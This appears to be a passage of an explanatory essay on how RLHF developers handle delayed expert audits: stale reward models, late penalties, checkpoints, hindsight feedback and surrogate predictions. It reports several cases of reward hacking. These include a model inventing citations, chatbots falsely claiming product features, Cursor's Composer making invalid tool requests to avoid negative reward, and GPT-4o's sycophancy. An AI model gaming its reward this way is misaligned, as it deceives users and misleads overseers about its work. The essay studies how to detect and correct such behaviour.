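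Tian and colleagues used answers up to 1,023 updates old, but those answers had correct scores from the start. In the citation example, there was a period when a wrong answer could earn more than a right one and spread. The maths experiments had no such period, so they show how stale data can destabilise training, but not how well a late penalty would reverse an exploit.

Audit penalties are also much larger than the scores in these experiments. When 60 per cent of answers are exploits, the raters' scores give each exploit an advantage of 0.16 and each honest answer an advantage of −0.24. The absolute values of these advantages add up to 192 over a batch of 1,000 answers. One late penalty of 30 is 16 per cent of that total, and an importance weight of 60 raises it to more than nine times the total. GRPO prevents a similar imbalance in the maths experiments by dividing by the spread of scores.

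## Carrying a late verdict over to the current model

An expert may spend hours looking for a cited study and find that it does not exist. By then, a penalty may be too noisy or may target text that the model no longer writes, but the finding is still true. Developers can use it in at least four ways. They can train the reward model on it, ask the current model the same question, hold back updates until the audit is finished, or return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it.

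The citation example gives a rough comparison, again with a lag of 50 updates and invented citations in 1 per cent of answers at the start. By update 60 the developers have verdicts on 200 answers from the first ten batches, about three of which contain an invented citation. By then, the share of answers with invented citations has grown to 80 per cent, and the model has produced about 16,000 such answers.

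### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Between audits, the model usually gets its scores from a reward model trained on an older policy's answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on comparisons of short video clips. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and didn't refresh the reward model afterward, and it learned only part of the goal. Some agents playing Pong avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies.

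Regular refreshing soon became normal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their best current policy, added the results to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one mostly from early models and the other an even mix of older and newer data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mix.

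For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer models to write the answers as training went on. Annotators increasingly found the two answers in each comparison about equally good. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six similar rounds.

Meta has since measured how badly an old reward model does on new data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which of two replies was better. Random guessing would agree with them 50 per cent of the time.

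| Reward model's latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September model had lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model, its accuracy fell from 61 per cent to 50. It then got no worse between October and December, although it should have if the policy's steady drift were the only cause. Each batch probably has its own peculiarities, which a reward model learns only by training on that batch.

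Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will match them best on the kind of answers it trained on. Even with unlimited old labels, it would still be wrong about new kinds of answers. They apply importance weights to the old labels so that its training focuses on answers the current policy might give. This improved results on summaries and chatbot replies without any new labels.

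### Teaching the reward model

In the citation example, the developers could add the three cases the experts found to the reward model's training data. If this works, the reward model gives lower scores to any answer with invented citations, including the current model's answers.

The penalty also becomes much more certain. If the retrained reward model detects 80 per cent of invented citations, the break-even penalty falls from 20 points to half a point (0.4 / 0.8). If the developers subtract one point, an invented citation scores 0.2 on average, against 0.6 for an honest answer. Under the simple growth rule, the share of invented citations then takes 60 updates to fall from 80 per cent back to 1 per cent, and the model produces another 16,000 of them during those updates.

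Three examples may not be enough, though. If the reward model needs 20, the developers must wait until update 75, and the total rises from 32,000 to about 59,000. A more basic problem is that an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so a reward model that can't look studies up may learn to mark down all citations.

The method fails if the policy has moved to a variant that the experts never saw. Suppose the model now attributes its claims to invented clinical guidelines, and the reward model recognises only 30 per cent of these claims. With a penalty of one point, the variant loses 0.3 points on average but gains 0.4 from the raters, so it keeps spreading. The reward model would have to recognise more than 40 per cent of the claims to stop it.

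Several groups have tried to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both models at every training step. In its maths experiments, training against a fixed reward model caused accuracy to fall from 58 per cent to below 52 at about step 120, while the reward model's scores rose nearly to the maximum. Updating both models avoided this collapse.

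Cooper uses a correct answer and a wrong one for each update of the reward model. A program picks a correct answer from the policy's own attempts, and an assistant model rewrites it into a wrong one. Experts couldn't work fast enough to keep up with these updates, but developers might borrow the rewriting step. An assistant model could use one late verdict to write hundreds of invented citations in different styles, including invented guidelines, for the reward model to learn from. Hong and colleagues did not test this use.

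Other methods adapt the reward model to changes in the policy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper's remedy gives the reward model information about the policy's internal states, which change during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers and reports faster learning. These methods may help a reward model apply what it has learned to new kinds of answers, but they can't provide evidence of whether a study exists.

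Fresh human verdicts therefore remain necessary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that, without them, a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcut.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained its models using both slow audits and a quick grader. The developers regularly audited the models' work offline for cheating and used what they found to repair the training tasks. Meanwhile, the grader set the reward of each confirmed cheat to zero before the algorithm calculated the advantages. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent throughout training, though that figure excludes any cheating that nobody recognised.

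Developers could also do without a trained reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, note that reward models go "stale" and take time to retrain. In one of their methods, an off-the-shelf language model follows written instructions to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred this method's results to those of a comparable trained reward model 60 per cent of the time. Developers could add the experts' finding to the rating model's instructions, and it would take effect at the next update. The rating model would still need some way to recognise an invented study.

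### Asking the question again

An expert's verdict applies to one answer, but the research behind it is useful for judging any answer to the same question. An expert who looks for a missing study will probably learn which studies on the subject exist. If the experts write this down, the developers can ask the current model the 200 audited questions, and an AI judge can quickly compare the new answers with the notes. Without notes, the new answers would have to go back to the experts, whose verdicts would again arrive 50 updates late.

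The reward model in *Cooper* works similarly. It reads a reference answer alongside the policy's answer, and judged 89 per cent of cases correctly on a benchmark for this task. But a maths problem usually has one correct result, whereas a medical question may have dozens of relevant studies. The experts' notes will miss some of them, so the judge will penalise real citations.

Suppose the 200 old questions make up a fifth of every batch from update 60, and the developers subtract four points for each invented citation in the new answers. The average penalty for an invented citation is then 0.8 points, the same as with the retrained reward model. The share again takes 60 updates to return to 1 per cent, and the total is again 32,000. The judge makes 12,000 checks in those 60 updates, which at Lambert's prices would cost $120,000 with experts at $10 each, or less than $120 with an AI model.

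This calculation assumes that penalties on the 200 questions change the model's answers to all the others. That may be wrong, because the model will have answered each of the 200 questions 60 times and may have learned to be honest only about those subjects. Developers would have to audit some new questions to find out.

Old questions can also be less useful for training than new ones. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts raised one measure of user engagement by 10.6 per cent and another by 1.6 per cent, compared with training on the older ones. The older prompts included the earlier part of each conversation, so they contained replies from an older model. A single medical question contains no model replies, so it should go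 out of date more slowly.

### Waiting for the audit

Developers can eliminate the lag by pausing updates until the audit is finished. But if they waited about eight hours for the experts after every ten-minute update, 1,000 updates would take almost a year instead of a week.

The developers could instead pause after every ten updates. The 200 verdicts would then arrive when 2.7 per cent of answers contained invented citations, rather than 80 per cent, and the model had produced fewer than 200 such answers. It would produce fewer than 300 more before training with the retrained reward model eliminated them. Training for 1,000 updates would take six weeks, but the developers could use the processors for another model during the pauses.

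Pausing helps only if the audit finds the exploit. If invented citations started at 0.1 per cent of answers instead of 1 per cent, the first 200 audited answers would have a 72 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, training would resume with the exploit undetected.

It is hard to know how long training can safely run between audits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small coding models in 325 runs on tasks with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the answers exploited one. The timing varied widely, even between runs with identical settings. Models that used a loophole more often at the start did not always reach that level sooner.

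Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of this process. After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the typical takeover point for a model with 4 billion, with an average error of about 11 per cent. Developers could use such predictions to schedule their audits. They could also search for an order of training tasks that delays the takeover. One such search found an order that let training run for nearly twice as long. But the simulator learns from runs in which someone has already identified the exploit, so it can't help with an exploit that nobody has found.

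Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, routinely waits for feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that users respond to a suggested edit within an hour, and that the company can release an improved version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Each new version must first pass automated tests. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that for another Cursor model, releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The lag measured in model updates is therefore close to zero, although hours pass. But these quick verdicts come from users, who may accept code with a mistake they haven't noticed.

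Meta usually waits longer. Nie and colleagues tested new versions on randomly chosen users for a week. On user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one measure of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The researchers now treat a preference rate above 65 per cent as a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model, and they can calculate this rate without waiting for the week-long test.

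Instead of pausing, developers can leave unaudited answers out of the updates. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares this kind of method with others. In the citation example, the model would learn from only 20 of every 1,000 answers.

Leaving answers out can also create a new exploit. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. The company now counts invalid requests as failures. An audit could have the same weakness if developers discarded every answer that the experts could not judge.

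### Going back to a checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. When a late verdict reveals an exploit, they can restore a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, correct the reward model and train again. A company can also return to an earlier version after releasing a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Going back also makes the experts' verdicts on answers from the first ten batches current again, because the model now in training is the one that wrote those answers, or one very like it. The verdicts therefore need no large importance weights.

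If the developers restore the model from before the first update and use the retrained reward model, invented citations decline from the start. The second run produces only about 100, so the total is still about 16,000, nearly all from the abandoned run. The developers lose ten hours of computing and anything useful the model learned in those 60 updates.

The best evidence for starting again comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which used a large reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the large model compared the latest policy's answers, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on its verdicts and then a new policy. The small models' scores came closer to the large model's over the rounds, though the gains faded after about three. Combining the comparisons from every round worked better than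 using only the newest, which supports the practice in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* of training the reward model on all of them.

Policies kept improving when every round started from the original checkpoint, but those that continued from the previous round did not recover from their early mistakes. In the third and fourth rounds, their average score from the large model never rose above zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. They also tried moving the parameters only part of the way from the old starting point to the latest policy, which produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

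This experiment suggests that a penalty can't always undo the damage, although the simple growth rule assumes it can. If almost every answer to a question contains an invented citation, honest answers may be too rare for the algorithm to reinforce. However, the policies had only 410 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps in each round, so 60 updates might do less lasting harm.

Restoring a checkpoint also won't fix the problem if the developers leave the scores unchanged. Invented citations already made up 1 per cent of answers at the start, so they would spread again in the same way. If every audit revealed a new exploit, the developers could keep restoring checkpoints without ever getting past update 60.

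### What each method costs

In the next table, each case runs until the model has completed at least 120 updates and no more than 1 per cent of its answers contain invented citations. The first row uses the reweighted 30-point penalty from the earlier example, starting at update 60. The last two rows also use the retrained reward model.

| Method | Invented citations produced | Expert verdicts | Total time |
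|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the old answers | 48,000 | 3,600 | 30 hours |
| Retrain the reward model | 32,000 | 2,400 | 20 hours |
| Ask the old questions again | 32,000 | 2,400, plus 12,000 quick checks | 20 hours |
| Pause after every ten updates | 400 | 2,400 | 120 hours |
| Go back to the start at update 60 | 16,000 | 3,600 | 30 hours |

Pausing produces by far the fewest invented citations, but an invented citation in a training run doesn't mislead patients. It matters mainly if it has a lasting effect on the model or if the developers release the model too soon. Going back discards the damaged model, so its 16,000 invented citations may matter less than the 32,000 that come from retraining the reward model alone. It takes ten hours longer than retraining alone and needs 1,200 more verdicts, which cost $12,000 at $10 each, while pausing takes 100 hours longer. If the exploit is still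 rare when the verdict arrives, retraining the reward model is probably enough.

Three of the rows depend on the assumption that the retrained reward model detects 80 per cent of invented citations. If it detected fewer than 40 per cent, invented citations would keep spreading even after a pause or a return to the checkpoint. Asking the old questions again relies on the experts' notes instead, so it may be the best of these methods for mistakes that don't show in the text, such as invented citations.

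## When a slower verdict is worth waiting for

If experts spent two minutes on each medical answer instead of a day, the audit lag would almost disappear. But experts can't find out in two minutes whether an obscure study exists, so they would be fooled about as often as the raters. The citation example assumed that experts always recognise an invented citation, which is realistic only if they have time to look it up.

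Other verdicts are late because the consequences of the answer haven't appeared yet. If a chatbot recommends a treatment or a television, the quality of the advice depends partly on what happens next. Someone who rates it immediately has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when customers rate a chatbot's advice only after seeing how it turned out. In their three tasks, a chatbot helps a customer shop, choose a restaurant or choose an online course. Each conversation involves three options with a price and eight features apiece. The chatbot can see the features but the customer can't, so a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution has to ask.

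The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers trained the chatbots with PPO or DPO on 10,000 of these comparisons per task. In one version, the customer compared the conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the larger model first simulated the outcome, so the customer knew whether the television had 8K resolution.

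Liang and colleagues scored each customer's decision by its utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction is also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
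|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71 per cent of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. That is the only outcome that scores below 0, so a smaller share could not have produced an average of −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have, and customers who believed those claims had every reason to give a high rating before they received the product.

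The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the outcomes. The third row supports this, since the small model was a less accurate simulator but still produced a positive utility. Medical advice would be a harder test because the shopping task came with a table of the true features, whereas a simulator that doesn't know whether a study exists could make an invented citation look harmless.

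The researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

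| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. But the purchases were imaginary, and the task took about five minutes. The experiment shows that people revise their ratings when someone tells them the truth, but customers who bought a real television might take weeks to discover a fault, or never notice it.

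The improvement also carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B scored 52 per cent on a question-answering test for false statements, compared with 41 per cent before training and 38 per cent for the version trained on immediate feedback.

Hindsight about the product someone bought doesn't reveal what a chatbot left out about the others. In one case, a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine.

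Liang and colleagues' theory also gives a rough idea of how long to wait. If a customer discounts the outcome by a factor γ per step, the most that the unseen future can change a comparison is

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of steps already seen and R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Waiting longer always helps, but by less and less.

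A simulated purchase takes almost no time, so the experiment compares better information with worse information at about the same lag. This is good evidence that hindsight can improve a verdict. But the experiment doesn't measure what is lost by waiting, so it doesn't show whether a real outcome that arrives weeks later would be worth the wait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public problem with quick ratings. After an April 2025 update, GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

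In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

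Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

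The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

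Slow expert feedback was only part of the problem. The testers had raised their doubts before the launch, so OpenAI had a better verdict than its users' ratings but gave it less weight. The doubts were vague, though, and with another week the testers might have worked out what was bothering them and built a test for it. Waiting would have done little harm, because users would have kept the previous version.

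The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The ratings may have been the main cause or just one of several.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with advice people come to regret, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may stay satisfied for a long time. Developers also need something to train on while they wait to measure long-term satisfaction.

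### Predicting the slow verdict from early signs

Doctors and economists often use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol after a few months instead of counting heart attacks for years. Online shops and streaming services face a similar delay when they judge new products, and they have developed ways to use the early measurement while still taking the later outcome into account.

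Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, use the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks that buyers will finish within 90 days. After one day, the shop already knows how far each buyer has read. The researchers therefore split the forecast in two:

P(finish | book) = sum over z of P(finish | z) · P(z | book)

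where z is how far the buyer got on the first day. Suppose 40 per cent of a new book's buyers read at least a third of it on the first day. From older books, the shop knows that 60 per cent of such readers finish, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Its forecast for the new book is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30 per cent, and it can make that forecast after one day instead of 90.

Mann and colleagues measure the delay in forecasts rather than days, much as audit lag is measured in updates. If books can come up in the worst possible order, regret grows with D × N for a forecaster that ignores the early sign and with D + N for one that uses the two-part forecast, where D is the delay and N is the number of books. With a delay of 90 forecasts and 1,000 books, D × N is 90,000 and D + N is 1,090, leaving out constants.

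This works only if the early sign contains everything about the book that matters for the outcome. In simulations where the early sign was pure noise, the two-part forecaster usually did worse than one that did not use it. To fix this, a third version added a correction for each item, learned from the final outcomes as they arrived. It did best on two real datasets, one of activity in software projects and the other of purchases from an online marketplace.

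The early signs can also accumulate. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted Spotify to recommend new podcasts that people would keep playing over 60 days. Their method predicts the 60-day total from the days seen so far, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and updates both each day. They used real listening records to compare it with two simpler methods, one that used only whether listeners came back on the second day and one that waited for the full 60 days.

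With a fixed set of 200 podcasts, the method that used every day's data did only slightly worse than a hypothetical method that had all 60 days of data at once. The method that used only second-day results kept making serious mistakes. Waiting for the full results was just as bad for the first 60 days but improved once they came in. When the researchers instead replaced one of 60 available podcasts every day, waiting lost that advantage, because each podcast had left the list by the time its results arrived. The method that used every day's data then had less than half the regret of either alternative. Similarly, when a model in training keeps finding new exploits, a perfect verdict may come too late to be much use.

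Spotify now uses the idea in its podcast recommendations, after a two-month test on its users. But without what it had learned from older podcasts, the method did about as badly as waiting. Developers who want to predict expert verdicts would likewise need past answers with both a quick score and a final verdict.

### Predicting what an expert will say about a chatbot

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply the economists' approach to language models. A cheap AI judge scores every answer, and a more expensive judge scores a small sample. They use the sample to learn how to predict the expensive score from the cheap one. Before trusting the predictions for another model, they get expensive scores for a few of its answers and check whether the average error is close to zero.

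The researchers tested this on 4,961 prompts with five versions of a chatbot. With expensive scores for 5 per cent of the answers, the method identified the better of two versions 99 per cent of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. One version was deliberately unhelpful, and its expensive scores were 0.31 lower than predicted. The check detected this, so they could reject the predictions for that version. However, the expensive judge was GPT-5 rather than a human expert, and the method compares finished models instead of training them.

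Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new versions by putting importance weights on old answers. Even with stabilised weights, this method identified the better version only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The old version had rarely produced the kinds of answers that the new ones typically gave. Predictions for fresh answers were right 94 per cent of the time on average.

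The citation example shows both the use and the limits of such predictions. Suppose experts give 1.0 to an answer with a real citation, 0.6 to an honest answer without one, and 0 to an answer with an invented citation. Raters give 1.0 to every answer with a citation. If 30 per cent of the citations are invented, the best prediction of the experts' score for an answer rated 1.0 is 0.7.

If the share of invented citations then rises to 60 per cent, the experts' average falls to 0.4, while the prediction stays at 0.7. Twenty new audits of answers with citations would usually reveal the error. But lowering the prediction to 0.4 would put answers with real citations below honest answers without citations, as happens with a reward model that can't look studies up. An automatic search for the study would be a better early sign, because it takes seconds and can usually distinguish real citations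 from invented ones. The experts could then spend their time on studies that the search can't find, and on checking whether the real ones support the answer.

### When an extra day pays for itself

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 bad answers a day because of some exploit. Experts who study it for one day have a 70 per cent chance of recognising it, and a second day raises the chance to 90 per cent. If they miss it, the bad answers continue until another audit catches it T days later. Measured in days' worth of bad answers, the expected cost is

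one day of study: 1 + 0.3 × T
two days of study: 2 + 0.1 × T

Waiting a second day is worthwhile if 0.2 × T is more than 1, so T must be more than five days. In general, the extra accuracy multiplied by the time a mistake would last must exceed the extra wait. The number of bad answers per day does not affect this threshold.

Developers can also act on the first day's verdict and let the experts continue. The last column of the table assumes that they do this and that the second day's work only adds to the first day's findings.

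| Days until the next audit | Stop after one day | Wait for the second day | Act after one day, but keep checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,900 bad answers | 2,300 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,300 |

With 30 days until the next audit, waiting for the second day prevents 5,000 bad answers. If the experts charge $10,000 for the day, each bad answer prevented costs $2.

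A spreading exploit strengthens the case for waiting here, because an exploit that the experts miss also keeps growing until the next audit. If the number of bad answers doubles every day, it is worth waiting the second day once the next audit is more than about three and a half days away.

Acting early and continuing to check is the best option in every row, but the calculation leaves out false alarms. If the quick verdict on good answers is wrong, the developers may spend a day training the model to avoid them. That matters less if they can restore an earlier checkpoint.

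The calculation also assumes that users keep getting bad answers while the experts work. Before an update launches, as in the GPT-4o case, users aren't getting those answers yet, so an extra day of review takes more of the experts' time and delays any real improvements in the update. Once people are using the model, the bad answers harm some of them every day the review continues.

Medicine also has to choose between checking decisions before they take effect and checking them afterward. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a trial in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments under three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes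 by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. At that rate, fewer than 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would get a prescription that a physician would have changed, and they would normally find out within about a day. In the third stage, finding out could take a week, and patients outside the sample might never hear. The system can prescribe only skin treatments from an approved list and doesn't handle severe acne, so most mistakes should do limited harm. But a physician who reviews a prescription the same day is also predicting whether it will work, since acne treatments usually take weeks.
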